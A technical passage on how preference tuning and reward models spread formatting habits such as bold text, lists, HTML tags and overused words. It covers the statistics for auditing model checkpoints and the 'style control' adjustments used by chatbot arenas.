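Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate as the mark of an unbiased model, which is right only if the feature has no value to the reader. It is a reasonable target for bold text on random words, or for two kinds of markup that look the same on the screen, such as `**word**` and `<b>word</b>`. But if most readers find a recipe easier to follow when its steps are numbered, a model should prefer the numbered version more than half the time, because the numbering makes the response better.

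Which format a reward model should prefer also depends on the request, since one user may ask for plain text to paste into a form and another for a checklist. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this by giving reward models four answers in different styles, with prompts that each call for a particular one. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 69.97% of pairwise comparisons. A model with no style preferences would do badly, because the correct answer is the one in the style the user asked for.

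A reward model can match people's average preference for lists and still misjudge each kind of request. Suppose people prefer lists in 95% of how-to answers and 15% of personal letters, while the model prefers them in 55% of each. With equal numbers of both, people and the model each prefer lists 55% of the time overall. But the model undervalues lists in how-to answers and greatly overvalues them in letters, and a language model tuned on its scores would learn to put lists in both. It is therefore more useful to compare the model's rate with the human rate separately for each kind of request.

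Even a perfect match with human verdicts doesn't show that the formatting helps. Raters who compare two answers for a minute may like a tidy layout that makes no difference to someone using the answer.

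## Finding the artifacts in what a model writes

A bias in a reward model affects users only if it reaches the model that writes the answers. Tests of the reward model can't show whether it does. Zhang and colleagues found that lists increased even under a reward model with almost no preference for them. An auditor therefore also has to count formatting in the tuned model's answers and compare it with the same model's answers from before tuning.

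### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in training. The comparison works like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that no training stage used. They should resemble real requests and include some for which formatting is out of place, such as condolence letters.
2. Mark the prompts that ask for markup, such as a web page, a table or a checklist, before reading any answers.
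3. Sample answers from the checkpoints before and after each training stage, with the same system prompt, randomness setting and length limit.
4. Run the detectors on the raw text, skipping blocks of code.
5. For each feature, report the share of answers that contain it and the number of instances per thousand words, separately for prompts that asked for markup and prompts that didn't.

Here is an invented example. An auditor collects one answer to each of 5,000 prompts from two checkpoints. HTML tags appear in 20 answers (0.4%) before preference tuning and in 105 (2.1%) after it. If the answers are independent, the z-score for the difference is

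$$z = \frac{0.021 - 0.004}{\sqrt{0.0125 \times 0.9875 \times \frac{2}{5000}}} \approx 7.7,$$

where 0.0125 is the share of all 10,000 answers with tags. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Suppose 150 of the prompts asked for HTML, and those prompts produced 15 of the 20 answers with tags before tuning and 25 of the 105 after it. The rise from 15 to 25 may just mean that the model follows instructions better. Answers with unrequested tags rose from 5 to 80, a sixteenfold increase, compared with about fivefold for all answers with tags.

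Both checkpoints answered the same prompts, so the auditor can compare them prompt by prompt. The z-score above instead treats the two sets of answers as if they came from unrelated prompts. Suppose both checkpoints used tags on 12 prompts, only the one before tuning did on 8, and only the one after tuning did on 93. McNemar's test, which the audit of training pairs also used, gives $z = (93-8)/\sqrt{101}$, or about 8.5. Pairing helps more with common features. Nearly any checkpoint will use a list for a recipe, for example, and pairing removes that shared variation.

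Pairing matters most when the auditor samples several answers to each prompt. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts also make 5,000, but if one answer to a question about web design contains a tag, most of the others probably will too. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, 5,000 answers carry about as much information as 900 independent ones, and the simple z-score falls from 7.7 to about 3.3. The auditor should instead calculate the change in the share of tagged answers for each prompt, and resample whole prompts to get a confidence interval. The auditor should also start by reading the prompts with the largest changes.

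In counts that Zhang and colleagues published for AlpacaEval's prompts, Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-it used bold text in 86.9% of its answers. Other developers tuned it further on preference pairs, and two of the resulting models used bold in 90.9% and 96.4%. The larger rise is under 10 percentage points, but the high starting rate left little room for more, and the odds of bold text roughly quadrupled. For very common or very rare features, auditors should report the change in odds as well. The share of answers with exclamation marks fell from 50.0% to 31.4% and 43.9% in the two further-tuned models. Google had already preference-tuned Gemma-2-9B-it, so these changes exclude any effect of that earlier tuning.

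### When counts and rates disagree

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang et al., NVIDIA) compares a model's formatting before and after reinforcement learning. It tunes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two reward models trained on the paper's own data, one on the English parts and one on the multilingual part, and uses an older NVIDIA reward model for comparison. The table gives averages per answer on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests, with Markdown counted outside code blocks. Rates in brackets are per 1,000 characters, calculated from the averages.

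| Model | Characters | Headings | Bold | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3,790 | 0.6 (0.16) | 5.7 (1.5) | 11.0 (2.9) |
| English reward model | 13,133 | 9.7 (0.74) | 25.3 (1.9) | 29.0 (2.2) |
| Multilingual reward model | 3,607 | 1.0 (0.28) | 5.7 (1.6) | 9.6 (2.7) |
| Older reward model | 4,154 | 1.7 (0.41) | 14.1 (3.4) | 18.3 (4.4) |

Tuning with the English reward model raised the number of list items from 11 to 29, but answers became three and a half times as long, so list items became less frequent relative to length. Tuning with the older reward model produced fewer list items per answer but packed them much more densely. The English reward model therefore looks worst for lists by count, while the older one looks worst by rate. Tuning with the English reward model mainly made answers longer. In one published example, the original model answered a request for a folk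 tune in a text notation with a tune and a short explanation. The retuned model added headed sections on the basics of the notation, how to play the tune and how to compose another.

Wang and colleagues say headings probably rose under the multilingual reward model because chosen responses in the multilingual training pairs had 263% more headings than rejected ones. This explanation doesn't work for bold text. Chosen responses had 76.5% more bold in the multilingual pairs and only 43% to 65% more in the English ones, but bold stayed flat under the multilingual reward model and more than quadrupled under the English one.

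Tests of the reward models gave a better warning. On RM-Bench, the English reward model's accuracy on short correct answers fell by 24.8 points when the incorrect answer became longer, compared with 6.4 points for the multilingual model. When both answers were detailed, adding Markdown to the incorrect one lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the English model and 4.0 points for the multilingual one. The reward models may not explain the whole difference between the tuning runs, because the team also used different prompts for each run, drawn from that reward model's training set.

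### Tracing a rise to the training pairs

If a feature becomes more common during preference tuning, the training pairs are a likely cause. The auditor can count the discordant pairs for that feature, such as `<strong>` tags, and then test the reward model on matched pairs. If HTML lists became more common but Markdown lists didn't, the pairs should show the same difference.

A clear rise can come from an imbalance too small to find this way. In the invented example, tuning multiplied the odds of a tag by about 5.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the idealized formula for how tuning amplifies a preference gives that increase for a bonus of only 0.17 in the reward model's score. With that bonus, the tagged answer wins 54% of discordant pairs. Confirming a 54% win rate takes about 1,100 discordant pairs, and a dataset where tags are rare may not contain that many.

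Retraining gives the strongest evidence, as in Geng and colleagues' runs with reversed and balanced pairs. An auditor with access to the training setup can run a smaller test by converting the tags to Markdown in both answers of every pair, repeating the tuning from the same checkpoint, and counting the tags in the model's output again. If the count no longer rises, the tags in the pairs caused the increase. Deleting the pairs that contain tags also works, but the auditor then needs a second run that deletes the same number of random pairs, because a smaller dataset could itself change the result.

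### HTML tags

Forum answers can bring HTML tags into training data even if their writers used Markdown, because Stack Exchange's public data dumps store every post as HTML. A team that builds training data from these dumps and skips the conversion to plain text or Markdown will train on strings like this one:

```
<p>Use the <code>mv</code> command:</p>
```

What a model learns from such strings depends on where the tags appear. In an unconverted forum pair, both answers contain `<p>`, so its presence can't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one, although a longer answer will have more of them. Tags such as `<strong>`, `<li>` and `<a>` appear only where the writer used bold, a list or a link. If upvoted answers have more of these tags, a model can learn to prefer them. The problem is worse when a forum answer is paired with one from a language model that writes Markdown, because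 every tag then identifies the forum answer. Supervised fine-tuning on unconverted text can also teach a model to write tags, without any preference label.

Whether readers notice stray HTML tags depends on the interface. Many chat interfaces render only Markdown and, partly for security, either delete HTML tags or show them as plain text, as in `<b>mv</b>` in the middle of a sentence. If the interface deletes them, the answer looks clean until someone sends the same model's output to an email or a spreadsheet, so the tags have to be counted in the raw text.

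Some tags outside code blocks are legitimate. Markdown has no syntax for a line break inside a table cell, so models use `<br>` there, and `<sub>` is a reasonable way to write a chemical formula. A detector that looks only for angle brackets will wrongly flag `List<String>`, which is ordinary Java, and miss character codes such as `&nbsp;`, which are also common leftovers from web pages. Closing tags without an opening tag are especially suspicious because they serve no purpose for the reader.

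HTML from forums could plausibly lead to stray tags in a model's answers, but no published study appears to have counted HTML tags in answers before and after preference tuning. The closest evidence comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which reports that formatting was unclosed or broken at a rate of 37% in a Meta chat model's Markdown. This shows that a tuned model can produce defective markup, but it doesn't cover HTML or identify which training stage was responsible.

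*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) examined how leftover markup could come to take up a larger share of training data. Developers often have one model write questions and answers about documents, then train another model on those questions and answers. The team scattered copies of a block of HTML-like residue through three document collections and had six models write questions about them. For several combinations of model and prompt, between 55% and 94% of the questions drew on the residue. The block also contained invented names and numbers, so the tags may not be why the models asked about it. The experiment didn't test whether a model trained on the questions would write tags.

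### Searching for features nobody listed

An auditor can look for unexpected habits by comparing how often each word or token appears before and after tuning. Let $a$ be a token's count in the later answers, $b$ its count in the earlier ones, and $A$ and $B$ the total numbers of tokens. The smoothed log-odds are

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a + s}{A - a + s} - \ln\frac{b + s}{B - b + s}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a+s} + \frac{1}{b+s}}},$$

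where $s$ is a small constant such as 0.5. Without it, a token that never appeared before tuning would have an infinite increase. Dividing by the standard error keeps rare tokens from dominating the list. Take two collections of two million tokens each. A word that goes from 1 occurrence to 20 has risen by 1,900%, and one that goes from 2,000 to 3,000 has risen by 50%. Their z-scores are about 3.1 and 14, so the common word ranks far higher. With 50,000 different tokens, chance alone would push roughly a hundred past 3.1 in one direction or the other, so the search needs a correction for multiple tests.

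The search should run on tokens, since many word counters discard punctuation, including asterisks, hash signs and angle brackets. It should also cover short phrases, because a phrase can be an artifact even when each of its words is ordinary. In the math problems of RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the phrase "step by step" multiplied the odds that a response was chosen by 3.75. For "let me help you solve this step by step", the figure was 22.7.

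The formula assumes that occurrences are independent, but words, like tags, cluster by topic. A word that appears 30 times in one answer is less interesting than a word that appears once in each of 30 answers. Counting the prompts whose answers contain a token, and comparing those counts prompt by prompt, largely solves this problem.

### Overused words

The best-known artifacts found in such searches are overused words like "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The words weren't unusually common in Wikipedia, news or earlier research abstracts, so copying from text of this kind is unlikely to explain the overuse. Juzek and Ward also didn't find the words to be typical of any regional variety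 of English.

They also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the abstracts. The version with fine-tuning and RLHF predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, while the version with only pretraining predicted them very slightly worse. This suggests that some stage of training after pretraining matters, but doesn't show which one. Predictability also depends on the whole abstract, and the 21 words are only a small part of it.

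In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had each model write the rest. From Base to Instruct, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more often than human authors did in the original second halves.

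The pair ranked words by percentage increase, which put "radar" seventh. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct carried the topic into its continuations, while Base did not. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, probably made the top twenty for a similar reason. Smoothed log-odds calculated on prompts would have ranked both words lower.

Llama 3.2-3B Instruct differs from Base in instruction tuning and safety training as well as preference tuning, but Juzek and Ward argue that preference tuning is the most plausible cause of the overused words. To support this, they had Instruct write many versions of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of those words. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to resemble the workforce that labels training data. After they excluded nearly half for inattention or haste, 4,039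 ratings remained. People chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

This is weaker support than it appears. The test that Juzek and Ward call highly significant treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is also 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55% and includes 50%. The significance they report for this model compares the rate with zero instead of 50%. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

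Some part of the training between Base and Instruct made these words more common, but the experiment doesn't show that raters' preferences were the cause. Comparing Instruct with a checkpoint saved after instruction tuning but before preference tuning would test this directly.

### "Rather than" and "not X but Y"

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had such checkpoints. Their paper, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studies antithesis, the habit of making a claim by rejecting an alternative. In computational linguistics papers, "rather than" rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, while "not X but Y" rose only from 0.10 to 0.13. When GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, wrote 400 papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, it used "rather than" in all 400, about twice per 1,000 words.

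Their detectors show how any before-and-after comparison can mislead. In a check of 50 matches from each period for the pattern "X, not Y", only 38% of the 2019 matches were real examples, compared with 94% in 2026. The raw rate rose about fourfold, but the rise was about tenfold after correcting for false matches. An auditor should check a detector on both sets of answers, because errors that differ between them can hide a real change or produce a false one.

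To look for a link between "rather than" and preference tuning, the team estimated how containing the phrase changed a response's odds of being chosen in four preference datasets, adjusting for length. The odds were 37% and 24% higher in two datasets with human labels, 9% higher in Tülu 3's data, and unchanged in UltraFeedback. The team then gave four reward models 424 sentences from research papers, with and without the "rather than" clause. The models scored the full sentence higher in 76% to 89% of cases. Much of this effect came from the added length, but the models also scored the original higher than a version with a neutral clause of the same length in 67% to 71% of cases.

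The checkpoint comparison gave a different result. Tülu 3 8B wrote papers from 46 titles and abstracts of 2026, at three stages of training:

| Checkpoint | Papers with "rather than" | Uses per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 11 of 46 | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 12 of 46 | 0.22 |
| Final model | 13 of 46 | 0.21 |

The share of papers barely changed and the rate fell by half. On titles from 2019, the phrase was rare at every stage. So preference tuning did not noticeably add the habit in this model. The test is weak because it rests on few uses and because the labels in Tülu's preference data only slightly favored the phrase. It doesn't show what would happen with a stronger preference in the data. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit in commercial models comes from the developers' preference data and objectives, which outsiders can't inspect.

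They also noticed one phrasing replacing another. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers based on the 2019 titles, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. A model could likewise replace bold labels with headings, so related formatting features should be reported together.

### Monitoring across releases

Meta made this kind of comparison part of routine development for the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues define an artifact feature as a function of the conversation and the response that returns either yes or no, such as whether the response contains "I feel like", or a number, such as how many emojis it has. They track these features in three places:

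- the chosen and rejected responses in the preference pairs
- the accepted and rejected candidates in rejection sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several answers for use in supervised fine-tuning
- answers from the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning

The team updates the list of features as the model changes. It also filters preference pairs by how much the two answers differ in length and emoji count.

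Even so, the share of answers with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12 of the team's 15. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but one measure of user engagement stayed flat and another fell by 2.9%. The team changed its annotation guidelines and data mix, and emoji use fell in later versions. Nie and colleagues interpret version 12 as overfitted to the reward model. Emojis were at most part of the problem, though, since version 11 had a similar jump in emojis and its engagement rose by up to 18.2%.

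### False alarms

Several things can look like a formatting artifact of preference tuning and have another cause:

- Asterisks and hash signs in code can still trigger detectors if the code is outside a marked block. If tuning changes how often a model puts code in proper blocks, the count of "bold text" can change with no change in bold text.
- Longer answers contain more of everything, and this affects shares as well as counts. If every 100 words have a 10% chance of containing bold, 27% of 300-word answers will contain some, and so will 61% of 900-word answers. Comparing answers of similar length helps.
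- A habit may come from pretraining. A model that has read millions of web pages can produce tags and lists before anyone tunes it, so a high rate in the final model is evidence about tuning only if the earlier checkpoints had a lower one.
- A habit may come from supervised fine-tuning, in which case the rise appears before preference tuning starts. That doesn't always clear preferences of responsibility. If a reward model selected the fine-tuning answers, as at Meta, its biases can enter at this stage.
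- Models copy the style of the conversation so far. Nie and colleagues confirmed that their model picked up undesirable habits from its prompts, which include earlier turns of the chat. If those turns came from an older model that loved emojis, the new model will seem to love them too, so the test set should include conversations with no earlier answers.
- A length limit can cut an answer off between an opening tag and its closing one. If tuned answers are longer, more of them will hit the limit, and broken markup will appear to rise.

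## Whether bold text and lists go with better answers

A model that uses more bold text and lists after tuning isn't necessarily worse for its readers. That depends on why people preferred formatted answers, and there are two rival explanations.

On the *bias reading*, formatting sways voters whatever the content. Someone skims two answers, one looks tidier, and it wins. On the *quality reading*, better answers also tend to be better organized. The formatting may itself help the reader, or the models that know most may simply be the ones that format most. Either way, winning answers will contain more bold text and lists, so counts of preference pairs can't decide between the two readings. Other observations could:

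| Observation | If the bias reading is right | If the quality reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds formatting to an answer and changes nothing else | The answer wins more votes, but readers are no better off | Readers find or understand things more easily, unless formatting only accompanies good content |
| An arena subtracts the contribution of formatting from its ranking | The ranking agrees better with tests of capability | The ranking agrees less well with them |
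| The task leaves formatting nothing to do, as in translating a sentence | Formatted answers still win more often | Formatted answers have little or no advantage |

Both readings can be partly true, and the mix may differ from task to task.

### How style control works

Arenas turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. Each language model $m$ gets a strength $\beta_m$, which plays the same part as an answer's score in a reward model. *Style control* adds the formatting of the two answers to the same equation:

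$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ A's answer has than B's, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the feature's weight. All the strengths and weights are fitted together, and ranking the models by $\beta$ gives the adjusted ranking.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles. In half of the battles, A's answer has one standard deviation more bold text than B's, and A wins 65% of those. In the other half, the two answers have equal amounts, and A wins 55%. The weight on bold is the difference between the two log-odds, $\ln(0.65/0.35) - \ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.42. Adjusting for bold text reduces A's lead in log-odds from 0.41 to 0.20. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, the lead falls from 70 points to 35.

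This calculation doesn't explain why A did better when it used more bold text. If voters liked the bold itself, the adjustment removes a bias. But A may have used bold mostly on subjects where it gave better-informed answers, with more material to organize. In that case, the adjustment takes away credit for the content of those answers.

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) brought the method to arenas. LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS controlled for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. It measured each relative difference as the count in A's answer minus the count in B's, divided by the sum of the two counts. On this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart.

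| What the ranking controls for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The weight of 0.249 on length means that a lead of one standard deviation went with 28% higher odds of winning, compared with 2% for bold. The weight on lists fell by almost three quarters once the regression included length, so length could explain most of the apparent advantage of lists. Controlling for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

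LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to be correct. Style control would attribute part of that benefit to style.

### How arenas use it now

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, the style weights were fairly stable over time.

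According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and in August 2025 the company made the unadjusted ranking the default for search. In May 2026 it added two more terms to the equation for several leaderboards. One corrects for a tendency to favor the answer on the left in battles that began as ordinary chats. That correction is uncontroversial because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality. Style control remains open to dispute because a clear layout may make an answer better.

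Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena that controls for length, the number of Markdown elements and loading time. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use Markdown when Scale AI called them through the API, and they tended to rank low. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. If an API setting caused the plain text, this adjustment makes sense, because the missing formatting then has little to do with the quality of the model's reasoning. But controlling for length and loading time as well put o3 back in 9th place, so the effect of adjusting for Markdown depends heavily on which other controls are included.

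The French government's arena, Compar:IA, turns style control on by default. On July 27, 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed in 4th. The rankings can differ so much that readers need to know which is more accurate.

### What 137,113 French votes show

The most detailed evidence comes from Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), who analyzed Compar:IA's votes in *What Wins a Vote?*. They kept French-language battles with a clear winner and dropped models with fewer than 100 battles, which left 137,113 battles among 116 models. In 11% of conversations, the user kept chatting after voting, so the researchers reconstructed and analyzed only the text visible when the user voted.

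They then fitted the style-control equation several times, adding more features each time. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a lead of one standard deviation in each feature. Every estimate controls for which model wrote each answer.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
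| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The right-hand column uses only the 127,092 battles for which the team had every measurement. With only the formatting features included, the estimate for bold on these battles was +20.4%, so the drop to +11.0% comes from adding features, not from excluding battles. In the final fit, the estimate for lists is no longer distinguishable from zero.

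These effects are modest. If two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win, 19% higher odds raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and 11% higher odds raise it to 53%. Formatting can still matter a lot in a ranking, because a model that uses more bold text in nearly every answer gets the small advantage in nearly every battle.

The language features include readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Variety is measured as the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's total length. Answers that led by one standard deviation in variety had 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger difference than for bold. Sentence length and readability added little. When the team added answer length to the formatting features, it had the largest weight, much as at LMSYS, but that weight shrank to +8.3% once the team included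 the overlapping language features.

The weights from the two arenas aren't directly comparable because LMSYS used a relative measure of the difference in counts, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference. If one answer has no bold phrases, the relative measure is the same whether the other has one or fifty, but the plain difference is fifty times as large with fifty.

### Single-turn and multi-turn conversations

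About 89% of the votes came after a single question. In the rest, the user had asked at least one follow-up before voting. Bold text mattered much less in these longer conversations:

| Feature | After one question | After several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

With length and language in the equation, bold still fell from +15.8% to +3.1%. Variety of vocabulary barely changed, from +16.2% to +13.7%.

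Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible structure may serve as a cue. Someone who has seen only one answer from each model has little evidence to judge by, so a clear layout could sway the choice. After several turns, the same person has seen how each model handles corrections and keeps track of the conversation. This would fit the bias reading, since people rely less on formatting when they have better evidence. It also fits a version of the quality reading in which formatting helps people navigate an unfamiliar answer.

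There are also more ordinary explanations. People choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or more patience. The counts also cover all of a model's answers up to the vote, so in a longer conversation the same gap in bold text is spread over more writing and may be harder to notice. Randomly assigning people to short and long conversations would address the first problem, and counting bold phrases per hundred words would reduce the second.

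### Differences between tasks

The team also sorted prompts into types of task, using keywords in the opening request. This was rough: nobody had validated the keyword rules on these data, and about a third of prompts fitted none of the categories. The estimates for bold were:

| Task | Battles | Change in odds for bold | 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9% | Yes |
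| Summarizing | 2,943 | +34.7% | Yes |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1% | Yes |
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7% | Yes |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1% | Yes |
| Math | 1,472 | +16.3% | No |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1% | Yes |
| Lists and tables | 2,956 | +7.8% | No |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | No |

Translation is the most interesting case because bold text has no obvious purpose in a translated sentence. If bold swayed voters regardless of content, it should have helped translations too. The estimate for translation is negative, which favors the explanation that bold goes with better answers, but it isn't clearly different from zero. With so few battles, a small advantage for bold could have gone undetected.

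Code blocks follow the same pattern, with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. A simple bias toward markup wouldn't produce this difference. Voters seem to have responded to whether the format suited the request. The overall estimate for code blocks was close to zero because it averaged over tasks where they help and tasks where they hurt.

Splitting the votes by subject instead of task gave a more uniform result. The estimate for bold was positive in all fourteen subjects, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, although the intervals for three of the smaller subjects included zero.

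### Why these are only associations

The equation controls for each model's overall strength, the most obvious confounder. Without this control, the estimate for bold in the full fit would be +29.1% instead of +11.0%, so much of bold text's raw advantage came from differences between models.

The remaining association can still have other causes, because a model's answers vary in quality. For example, Movva and colleagues found that arena voters strongly disliked refusals, and a refusal is usually a short, plain paragraph. When one model refuses and the other gives an organized answer, a vote against the refusal looks like a vote for formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals, correctness and prompt difficulty among the factors their equation leaves out.

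A style weight can be misleading. In Scale AI's arena, answers that took longer to load won more often, even with length and Markdown in the equation, though few people like waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more thorough work, or that the equation may lack some other feature of the slower answers. Similarly, people may associate bold text with more thorough work, or bold text may appear alongside another feature that the equation lacks.

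The best evidence that formatting itself can win votes comes from matched pairs, where people's preference for the more structured version has ranged from slight to overwhelming (see the section on testing reward models and judges). So part of the association in arenas is probably causal. That doesn't by itself make it a bias, because the formatting may actually help readers.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found that models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was still 0.46 after style control, which removes the advantage that the equation attributes to formatting. This fits the view that formatting goes with better answers, but the evidence is circular because both sets of ratings come from the same votes.

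### Do adjusted rankings track capability better?

Tests that don't depend on votes avoid this circularity. If style control mainly removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with such tests than the raw one does. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

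| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
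| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, but every 95% interval for the change includes zero, so the adjustment may have made no difference or even raised the correlations slightly. The seven results are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because each comparison used the same votes and many of the same models.

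The adjustment is unlikely to have greatly improved the agreement between arena rankings and capability for the 38 models compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the interval for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054. A large improvement would be expected if formatting badly distorted the rankings. For the benchmarks with about ten models, the intervals are too wide to support a firm conclusion.

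GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved so far on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, aren't among the 38. The adjusted ranking places GPT-5.3 above Mistral Medium, as many people would expect, but that expectation comes from other evaluations and general reputation, so it is weak support for the method. Some surprising results also remain after the adjustment, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranking above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

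Even a clear fall in the correlations wouldn't prove that formatting improves answers. Newer models may both format more heavily and score higher on benchmarks, so formatting could be a sign of a capable model without helping readers. Benchmarks like these also measure only whether an answer is right, not whether it is easy to follow.

The team also compared the rankings with LMArena's. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation slightly in all four versions tested, by between 0.008 and 0.072, but every interval again included zero. Both sets of rankings come from human votes, so agreement between them can't show that either arena measures capability.

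### The case for publishing both rankings

Given these results, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on presentation, which is useful even if nobody can say which position is right. Across the 116 models in the study, adjusting for formatting changed the ratings only a little overall, with a correlation of 0.985 between the two sets, but some models moved many places. Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also included length and language, 36 models moved by at least ten places.

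They also ask arena operators to state what the adjustment removes. Operators may reasonably choose to control for length, but doing so also removes some of the credit for completeness. Publishing only the raw ranking, however, gives developers who want a high position a reason to make their models' answers more conspicuous.

In an audit, a fall in rank under style control therefore shows that a model formats more than its rivals, but it doesn't prove a formatting bias. In the French data, the correlation between a model's average amount of formatting and its change in rating was −0.98, so the adjustment moved models down almost exactly in proportion to how much they formatted, whether or not the formatting was useful.

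### Readers who prefer paragraphs

All the estimates so far are averages over voters, and voters differ. Community Alignment, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, records which annotator made each choice, so the team could estimate a separate preference for each person. They assumed that annotators' weights on a feature follow a bell curve, and estimated the curve's average and its spread, which is wider when annotators disagree more.

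Annotators disagreed most about the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Their weights for this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Paragraphs were the least popular feature on average, yet the team estimates that 18% of annotators prefer them to lists. This estimate comes from the fitted model, not from counting annotators. If the 18% was calculated from a normal distribution of weights, the average weight is about −0.38. An annotator one standard deviation above the average would then be roughly indifferent, and one who is one standard deviation below it would dislike paragraphs about twice as much as the average annotator.

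Because all the answers came from one language model, differences between stronger and weaker models can't explain the preference for lists. But answers to the same prompt differed in content, and the analysis adjusts only for length.

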